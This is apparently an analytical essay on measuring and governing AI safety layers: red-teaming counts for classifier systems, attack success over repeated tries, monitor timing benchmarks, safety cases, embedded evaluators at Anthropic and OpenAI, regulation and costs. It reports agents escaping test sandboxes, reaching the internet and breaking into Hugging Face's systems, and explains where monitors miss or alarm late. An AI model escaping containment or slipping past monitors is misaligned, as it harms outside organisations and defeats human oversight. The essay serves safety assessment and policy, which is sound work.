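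Comparing two ways of finding harm also gives an estimate of what both have missed. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If employees report 20 real cases in a month and the monitor had already flagged 18 of them, the monitor seems to catch about 90%. If it flagged 90 real cases in total, there were probably about 100, and it missed about ten. The estimate assumes that the two methods find cases independently. OpenAI's employees and its March monitor probably didn't, so their complete agreement doesn't imply a miss rate of zero.

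### What a red-teaming count can show

Red-teaming tests all the layers together against people who are looking for a way through, so it resembles a real attack more closely than the other methods do. Its results are usually small counts, which are easy to read too much into.

Cunningham and colleagues report such counts for Anthropic's four classifier systems. The last column below gives the range of true rates that would fit each count at 95% confidence if every attempt were independent:

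| System | Attempts | High-risk discoveries | Discoveries per million attempts | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Cascade with a probe as first check | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

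The newest system has the lowest rate, but this may be luck. At its predecessor's rate of 5 in 569,000, the expected number of discoveries in 198,000 attempts is

λ = 198,000 × 5 / 569,000 ≈ 1.74

and the chance of seeing one or none is

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) ≈ 0.48

A system no better than its predecessor would have done this well about 48% of the time. Even a result of no discoveries would have proved little, because such a system would have had an 18% chance of achieving it. To bring that chance below 5%, the red-teamers would have had to make about 340,000 attempts.

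If all four systems were equally strong, the first would have accounted for 13 or more of the 21 discoveries only about 4% of the time. The counts are therefore fairly good evidence that the later designs are better than the original, but almost no evidence of how the later designs rank against each other.

The conditions also changed between tests. Anthropic altered the questions and the payments to red-teamers before it tested the first cascade. The oldest system guarded a different model from the next two, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much.

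A more basic problem is that attempts are not independent. Each attempt is one query, and testing an attack on all eight forbidden questions takes at least eight queries, so 198,000 attempts amount to fewer than 25,000 complete trials. The red-teamers spent a little over 1,700 hours on the newest system, or nearly two attempts a minute, and many attempts were presumably small variations on the one before. Hundreds of queries may come from a skilled person refining an attack that is close to working, or from a beginner whose attacks never had a chance. The amount of evidence therefore depends more on how many capable people tried, and for how long, than on the number of queries.

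The single classifier and the first cascade had almost the same discovery rate per attempt, but the red-teamers who found high-risk weaknesses in the cascade needed 33 hours on average, less than for the single classifier. One attack on the single classifier that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours to find. There were too few discoveries to tell which system is stronger by either measure.

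A count from a paid programme can also understate what attackers can do. No participant found an attack on the first cascade that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme defeated that system using considerable effort and automated tools.

A successful attack may still yield a poor answer. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attack methods on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Anthropic's red-teaming therefore counts an answer as harmful only if it meets at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer would. This rule is sensible, but the threshold of half is a judgement, and a capable attacker might need less.

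### Why the number of tries matters

An attack success rate means little without the number of tries behind it. Take the success rate of about half in ten attempts from the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*. If the attempts were independent, each would have a 6.7% chance of success, and an attacker with 50 would succeed

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

of the time. But the same result would appear if half of the targets gave way at once and the other half never did. In that case, 50 attempts would succeed no more often than ten. A figure for ten attempts therefore leaves anything from 50% to 97% possible for 50, and only a longer test can narrow that down.

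The figure is also old. It comes from AI developers' own reports on models released between April 2024 and July 2025, each tested shortly after its release, and it covers only prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. It should not be treated as a measurement of the models in use at the end of 2026. The update also describes an exercise open to the public in which participants carried out more than 60,000 successful prompt injection attacks.

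The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on other layers. Suppose each attempt has the 6.7% chance of success given above, and the developer closes an account after three attempts. The attacker then succeeds 19% of the time. With five accounts the chance rises to 65%, so the value of closing accounts depends on how hard it is to open new ones. Red-teamers whose accounts stay open whatever they do are testing the classifier without this protection. Developers should publish success rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts, and say whether the account checks were on.

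### Whether the alarm comes in time

Like StepShield, the newer benchmark in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures whether a monitor raises its alarm in time to stop an agent. The paper compares 17 versions of a monitor on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. The transcripts cover two threats. In one, a user spreads a harmful goal over several requests, and in the other, a harmful instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email.

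Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor on a harmful transcript only if its first alarm falls inside a labelled window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the act that completes the goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and passes on the stolen data at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would stop an agent that had done nothing wrong, and one at message 71 would come after the theft.

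The monitors were also scored by AUC, a common measure that ignores timing. AUC is the chance that a monitor will score a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on the first threat and 0.99 on the second. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on the second. This suggests that developers should have their monitors judge the agent's actions, wherever the danger comes from.

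The results were worse when timing was included. Every monitor did poorly at raising its first alarm within the window for the first threat, even though that window was typically ten messages long, compared with two for the second. A developer that chose a monitor by AUC alone could get one that detects harmful sessions very well but rarely interrupts them at the right moment.

The threshold in these tests allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, far too many for a busy service. Another AI model wrote the agents' replies and simulated the results of their tools, so the transcripts may be tidier than real ones. Pramod and colleagues expect the results to overestimate safety, because real attackers devise more inventive attacks than those in a benchmark.

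Detection must also be weighed against cost, which varies a good deal between these monitors. Some judge only the agent's messages, some judge every message, and one design runs two checks on each message from the agent. In a session of 70 messages, half of them from the agent, the first kind runs 35 times and the others 70. The amount of text read affects cost more than the number of runs. A monitor that reads only the agent's latest message reads 35 messages in total, while one that rereads the whole session each time reads 1,260, or 36 times as many, unless it can store its earlier calculations. Each score is also an average of several runs, which adds to the cost. A developer comparing monitors should therefore plot the share of harmful sessions caught in time against the cost per session, and stop increasing spending where the curve flattens.

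### Putting the evidence into a safety case

After doing all this, a developer still has to decide whether the resulting counts, rates and incident reports justify going ahead. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that other people can challenge it.

The argument starts from one main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each of those with evidence. For a training run, the main claim might be that no agent will do serious damage outside the company. It could rest on these smaller claims:

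- The sandbox keeps the agent off the internet. (Evidence: attempts by red-teaming agents to break out.)
- If an agent does get out, a monitor detects it within 15 minutes. (Evidence: replays and planted cases.)
- Somebody stops the agent within another 15 minutes. (Evidence: unannounced drills.)
- An agent cannot do serious damage in half an hour.
- No single fault can disable both the sandbox and the monitor.

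The last two claims are the hardest to support, and testing each layer separately would not cover them. The September incident would have been evidence against the third claim.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases have three headings: technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI is right to give investigations equal standing with the safeguards, because an incident is evidence that some claim in the safety case was wrong, and the developer needs to find out which one before relying on the case again. If OpenAI had treated the June alert that way, it would have had several weeks to act. OpenAI describes the guidelines as initial, expects them to change, and is working on a framework to turn them into settled practice.

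Civil aviation has long worked like this. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents promptly, investigators look for the fault, and regulators order repairs or, in extreme cases, ground the aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

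### How much confidence a critical system needs

Bloomfield and Rushby's main objection to relying on tests is that testing alone is enough only for everyday risks, while graver risks demand much lower failure rates. In their rough levels of assurance, which they call speculative, a failure rate of one in a thousand needs only weak assurance, one in a million needs modest assurance, and one in a billion needs strong assurance, as for fatal aircraft accidents. They suggest one in a trillion for an AI system that could threaten humanity's existence.

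If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, engineers would therefore need to test the system for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than a century.

Aircraft makers examine a system's design so that they can rely on it for longer than they have tested it. If engineers have good reason to be 95% confident that the system contains no faults, n hours of testing without a failure can support a prediction of roughly 10n more failure-free hours. They can then test for 10,000 hours, rely on the system for 100,000 hours in its first year, and use that experience to justify the next year's use. The method assumes that the future will resemble the past. That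 assumption is weaker for an AI service, because its developer may replace the model within weeks and its attackers keep learning.

The larger obstacle is that nobody can yet examine a language model as engineers examine flight software. Training shapes its inner workings by trial and error, and they are still too poorly understood to support that kind of confidence. One discovery in 198,000 attempts measures how often certain people succeeded per query. At that rate, a million similar queries would produce about five more discoveries, which is above the one-in-a-million level.

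Adding layers isn't enough by itself, because one cause can make several layers fail together. Three layers that each miss one case in a thousand would together miss one in a billion if their misses were independent, but about one in ten thousand if 10% of each layer's misses came from a cause shared by all three.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing as little trust as possible in the AI and guarding it with simpler systems, ending in conventional software that engineers can fully check. Some existing layers fit this description because they do not depend on a model's judgement, such as a missing network connection, a permission check on a database or a switch that withdraws a job's right to run. A safety case is stronger if its most important claims rest on layers like these. But no simple device can tell a recipe for a poison from a chemistry lesson. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge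 that many guards will need AI to perceive what they are guarding against. For those, the developer has to rely on diverse detectors and on tests that can support only modest claims.

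## Outside evaluators and regulators: what they add and what they cost

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to release the model. Even honest staff can give their own work the benefit of the doubt when a result falls close to a limit. An outside evaluator has no launch date to meet, and can also check whether the layers described in the safety case are running.

### What a company cannot check for itself

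In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

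Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but another accurate description would have been less reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers could not easily have worked this out from the public version.

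Outsiders can also look for missing layers. OpenAI's monitors were switched off for the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An inspector could have found this gap by comparing a list of all the company's workloads with a list of its monitors. Checking only how well the monitors worked in July would have missed it.

Most outside testing has not allowed this kind of inspection. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and outside teams examined GPT-5 for abilities such as deception and cyberattack. These testers learn about the model but little about the company. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers also often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable.

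### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them "employee-like access" in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. The companies have carried out these promises quite differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The six-person team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and the company cannot veto what they publish, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more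 limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, each working on an agreed question. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of OpenAI's assessors, as described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
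|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing since October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, old transcripts and safety case documents |
| Scope | Risk assessments | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
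| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | One report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's other two assessors, METR and Goodfire, have different jobs. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors may have missed, and has a preliminary agreement to test those monitors. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, but does not say this about any of the other assessors.

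The rules about talking to staff may matter more than the list of files. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would need to find the gap in the records or get OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

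Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. She objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

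EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that this might leave its main questions unanswered. An inconclusive report would still be useful if it explained which missing records made it inconclusive. But readers may wrongly take "we found no evidence" to mean that the evaluators searched thoroughly.

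OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company's principles for outside assessment include time to fix a problem before the public hears of it. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, because publishing it early would help attackers, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company has misjudged a risk. OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra ready to reject 25 days after releasing Astra, so even a month's delay could mean that a report describes a model the company has already replaced.

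### Dependence on the company

An evaluator can get more access without the public getting more evidence. In its longest assessment at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster.

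METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to reveal whether they depended on redacted material. These rights are valuable because readers at least know what is missing. But readers cannot check the reasoning, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic and need good reason to think METR is independent.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's people from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has there.

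METR's readiness to contradict Anthropic about the early warning threshold is some evidence that friendships have not silenced it. But the strongest reason to doubt its independence is that its access still depends on the company's goodwill. METR's August report on the Hugging Face incident acknowledges that a harsh investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions.

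Some of OpenAI's terms reduce this dependence. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what it got and how any refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full, unredacted report. The committee can overrule executives who want to suppress a finding, but it is part of the same organisation. A regulator with a legal right to the unredacted report would be a better recipient.

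### What one investigation cost

The Hugging Face investigation is the best example of the resources outside scrutiny requires, because METR published so many details. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

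METR used AI to do most of the reading. OpenAI first let the team process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, one reading of all of them would involve

1,300 × 5 million = 6.5 billion tokens

Reading the material once would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. Investigators usually ask more than one question, and each new question may require another reading. Twenty readings would take 54 hours at the first limit and under six hours at the last. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 years of full-time work to read the same material once.

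OpenAI gave METR free API credits, which METR estimates were worth roughly $400,000, or about $67,000 for each day on site. Salaries probably cost much less. If all three investigators worked full time for the four weeks from the first visit to publication, at an assumed $6,000 a week each, their time would have cost $72,000. METR took no payment from OpenAI, so it had to fund its staff from other sources.

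The investigation also required work from OpenAI that is harder to price. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, who were still dealing with the incident, and other employees had to assemble data. OpenAI's cyber classifiers initially interfered with METR's analysis, presumably because transcripts of an attack look like an attack, so the company gave the team a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers.

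The later visits were probably worth their cost. For the first two, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR checked that set by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The two-day investigation originally planned would have relied on about a fifth of the transcripts, as selected by OpenAI.

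Even so, the investigation left out much of what this layered arrangement needs an outsider to check. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the role of the test itself. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The team could not search the company's systems directly or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away.

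METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic needed more people and perhaps less computing. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it.

### What the law requires

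Nobody was required to give METR access. Platformer noted that OpenAI did not have to publish so much about the incident, and in October *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) observed that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The law has begun to limit that freedom, mostly by requiring reports, but it leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the companies.

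The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in more detail how to do this. Developers may sign it or show in another way that they meet the Act's requirements. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

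California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. The two sets of rules cover the layers as follows:

| Layer | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watch for serious risks after release | Publish how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents |
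| Testing | Evaluate models for serious risks with up-to-date methods | Publish how the company tests for catastrophic risk, and summarise the results when releasing a model |
| Access and security | Set a security goal and protect unreleased models against named types of attacker | Publish how the company protects unreleased model weights |
| Human decisions | Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead, and assign responsibility | Publish how the company governs its safety process |
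| Outside assessment | Use independent evaluators, with some exceptions | Disclose how far outsiders took part; no audit required |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The California law works mainly by making companies publish their promises and penalizing them up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promised little monitoring would therefore have few monitoring commitments to break. The EU code is more demanding, but some of its terms are vague. Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Anthropic and OpenAI could both plausibly claim that their arrangements, with METR and Transluce respectively, meet this standard.

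New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it follows California's law closely, but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither state requires a company to install a classifier, limit an agent's permissions or have a person approve the agent's actions.

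Other states may go further on outside assessment. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says the company supports independent audits in legislation under consideration in Massachusetts, as well as two California bills that were awaiting the governor's decision in September. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified assessors, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. Lehane also wants companies to notify anyone whose systems their models break into during testing, which would cover a case like Hugging Face's.

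### Release testing in the United States

The US government has more power over releases than any state, but has given little explanation for how it has used it. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

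A government that can keep a model off the market can impose requirements that the developer cannot waive, which no embedded evaluator can do. But this safeguard is hard to assess when the requirements are secret. As of early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which tests a model must pass, how often the testers miss something, or whether they treat every company alike. Developers that do not know the requirements also have trouble preparing for them.

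Amodei opposes a general pause, but he proposed a fuller set of rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give evaluators more time than a six-week pilot or a 30-day test.

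David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry controls its own regulation. Large companies can benefit from expensive rules even when they have to obey them, because smaller competitors find the cost harder to bear. For example, if inspection and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they would take 4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million, but only 0.1% at one earning $20 billion.

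The charge does not fit every part of the plan. A mandatory wait before using a stronger model would slow the leaders most and give competitors time to catch up. OpenAI is also asking for mandatory rules, but Lehane explains that it wants them to apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories, not to start-ups. The companies' influence over the details is a better reason to worry. They are drafting standards together, choosing the first embedded evaluators and deciding what those evaluators may see. A law that adopted these arrangements unchanged would leave the companies in charge of much of their own supervision.

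### Who pays the supervisors

Public bodies have had modest budgets for this work. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute advertised funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office had over 125 people that year, but they also worked on innovation and other policy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation grew out of the US AI Safety Institute, which was to receive up to $10 million in 2024. These figures are from before AI companies' models began breaking into other organisations' systems, and the bodies may have grown since. Still, the AI analysis alone for 25 investigations like METR's would use up a $10 million budget.

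The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors, usually at least two, at every operating nuclear plant. The plant's owner must give them free office space and let them go where they need to. Anthropic also supplies METR with a workspace, but the nuclear inspectors are federal employees, and the plant's owner has no say in who they are and can't end the arrangement after a bad report.

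US law requires the commission to recover nearly all of its budget, with certain exceptions, through fees charged to the industry. In recent years, owners have paid roughly $5 million a year for each operating reactor, plus hourly charges for the commission's work on that reactor's site. Congress still decides how much the commission may spend, and owners owe the same fees even if they dislike an inspector's finding.

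AI companies could afford something similar. Placing 12 inspectors at each of six companies, at $400,000 per inspector a year including overheads, would cost about $29 million a year. Four investigations a year like METR's would bring the total to a little over $30 million. If the six companies had combined annual revenue of $60 billion, a fee of about 0.05% of revenue would cover it. The companies would also have to provide data and staff time, as OpenAI did in August.

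It matters less whether the money comes from the industry than whether a company can withhold it:

| Source of money | What a company can do after an unwelcome finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from the company | Hire someone else next time | The evaluator loses income by being strict |
| Free computing from the company | Stop supplying it | An evaluator may be unable to afford large investigations without it |
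| Donations | Nothing directly, unless donors have ties to the company | The money may not keep up with the work |
| General taxation | Lobby for a smaller budget | A new government can cut it |
| Compulsory industry fees | Lobby for lower fees, but pay meanwhile | The regulator may come to depend on a few large companies |

METR is funded by donations and uses free computing. It refuses payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but $400,000 in computing credits is still a large contribution, and METR could not have done the same investigation without it. A public fund that bought computing for evaluators would remove this dependence at little extra cost.

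Compulsory fees do not guarantee independence if companies can choose whom to pay. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it regulated, and banks could switch to it from other regulators. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, did so in 2007, shortly before heavy losses on its loans led to its sale. Congress later abolished the office. A system of approved AI auditors could fail in the same way if each developer picked its own, since the least demanding auditor would probably attract the most business. Having the regulator assign auditors would avoid this, even if developers still paid them.

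Assigned inspectors can also grow too close to the people they inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits a resident inspector to seven years at one plant. AI evaluators may need a shorter limit, since some know the companies' staff socially before they start.

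## What the layers cost a developer, and how many are worth having

Most of a developer's safety costs come from computing, staff, lost use and lost time, while inspectors' fees would be one of the smaller items. Some of the main costs rise with every request, and others are about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million.

| Cost | Does it grow with use? | Example |
|---|---|---|
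| Computing for classifiers and monitors | Yes | About 1% of the cost of running the model for Anthropic's chat classifiers |
| Slower responses | Yes | 0.7 seconds per step for one monitor of coding agents |
| Wrongly refused requests | Yes | 50,000 per 100 million harmless requests at a rate of 0.05% |
| Reviewers and investigators | Yes, above a minimum | About five people to keep one post staffed day and night |
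| Building and testing safeguards | Mostly fixed for each model | Retesting a probe after a model update |
| Legal compliance and safety cases | Mostly fixed for each company, model or training run | Safety documentation for a training run |
| Postponed releases | No, but a bigger business loses more | GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back |
| Interrupted research | No, but a bigger research programme loses more | OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 |

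OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. Inference is only part of the work of training, so monitoring takes up a smaller share of a computing cluster than the fifth that eWeek described. If monitored inference made up half of a cluster's work, monitoring would add 10 units of work to every 100, or about 9% of the new total. OpenAI also says that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, so it has to come out of profits or investors' money.

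Even a low refusal rate produces many refusals on a busy service. Anthropic gave rates of 0.38% for its first improved classifiers and 0.05% for their successor, although it measured them in different ways. For every 100 million harmless requests, those rates would mean 380,000 and 50,000 refusals. If each person spent two minutes rewording the question, that would take about 12,700 hours at the higher rate and 1,700 at the lower. Some people would switch to another company's model instead. If that model had weaker safeguards, the developer would have lost a customer without making anyone safer.

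A false alarm does more harm when it interrupts an agent. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Notebookcheck's *OpenAI Astra* reported that harmless tasks in ChatGPT and Codex might slow down, pause or stop. If a false alarm pauses an overnight task at midnight and the user doesn't notice until morning, they lose most of a night's work.

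Staff can be a large expense even at a company that already has a safety team. After reviewing more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which models had escaped their test environments. It then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (千龙网, 2026). At an assumed $400,000 a year each, including overheads, those engineers would cost about $60 million a year. Anthropic also loses the product work they would otherwise have done.

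### Fixed costs and small developers

Fixed costs are a bigger burden for a small developer because it has fewer users to spread them over. A hypothetical set of safeguards might cost $10 million a year to build and maintain, plus 1% of the developer's computing bill. A company that spends $2 billion a year on computing would pay $30 million, or 1.5% of that bill. A company that spends $20 million would pay $10.2 million, or 51%.

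A small company can avoid most of this by building its product on a larger developer's model or by paying per request for a classifier. Hundreds of products may then depend on the same classifier, which exposes them to a common-cause failure, because a harmful request that gets past it in one product will probably get past it in the others.

The safety documentation OpenAI proposes is a fixed cost for each training run. If ten people took four weeks to write it, their time would cost about $310,000 at the same assumed salary. That is 0.3% of the cost of a $100 million run but 31% of a $1 million one. A requirement limited to frontier runs would therefore spare most small developers this cost.

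Companies also have to show that they obey the law, which can mean describing the same safeguards more than once. OpenAI's staff, for example, have to keep the Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework consistent whenever the safeguards change.

Organisations that estimate compliance costs often have an interest in the result. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it put the cost of meeting the requirements at about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission wanted the law to pass, so it had a reason to prefer low figures.

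The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, published a much higher estimate the same year. It put the Act's cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years, and said a small or medium-sized business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's cost study, objected that the Center had misused the study's figures. Much of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality management system from scratch, which many companies would not need to do.

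Both estimates are for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. They came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models, so they are a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic pays.

California's SB 53 spares small developers most of these fixed costs through its $500 million revenue threshold.

### What OpenAI's pauses interrupted

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its research because its safeguards were not ready. Forlini reported that this was the company's first pause in any of its AI development over safety. Some work stopped for two weeks and some for longer, while research on customer-facing products continued. A second pause followed in September, after an agent in training reached the internet.

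| Work affected | When it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Immediately after the July incident | OpenAI soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one by one |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | For two weeks before the announcement on 18 August | It resumed after OpenAI strengthened its research environments and monitoring |
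| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Smaller runs and evaluations continued, to gather evidence about behaviour and safeguards |
| Many Astra workloads | Still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI was moving them to more secure environments, starting with safety research |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October |

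According to 千龙网, the second pause also covered work in which the latest models used tools, but it did not affect ChatGPT or the service OpenAI sells to software developers. OpenAI decided not to restart the training run in which the agent had reached the internet. It planned a new run with more measures to keep the model on task, so it lost at least some of the computing already used for the old run, as well as the 11 days.

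OpenAI has not said how much the pauses cost, but the cost of idle hardware gives a rough idea. Leaving 100,000 processors idle for two weeks, at $2 an hour each, would cost about $67 million. The actual loss depends on how many processors OpenAI could use for the smaller runs, evaluations and product work that continued. A delay to the next model could cost more, especially if customers moved to a competitor.

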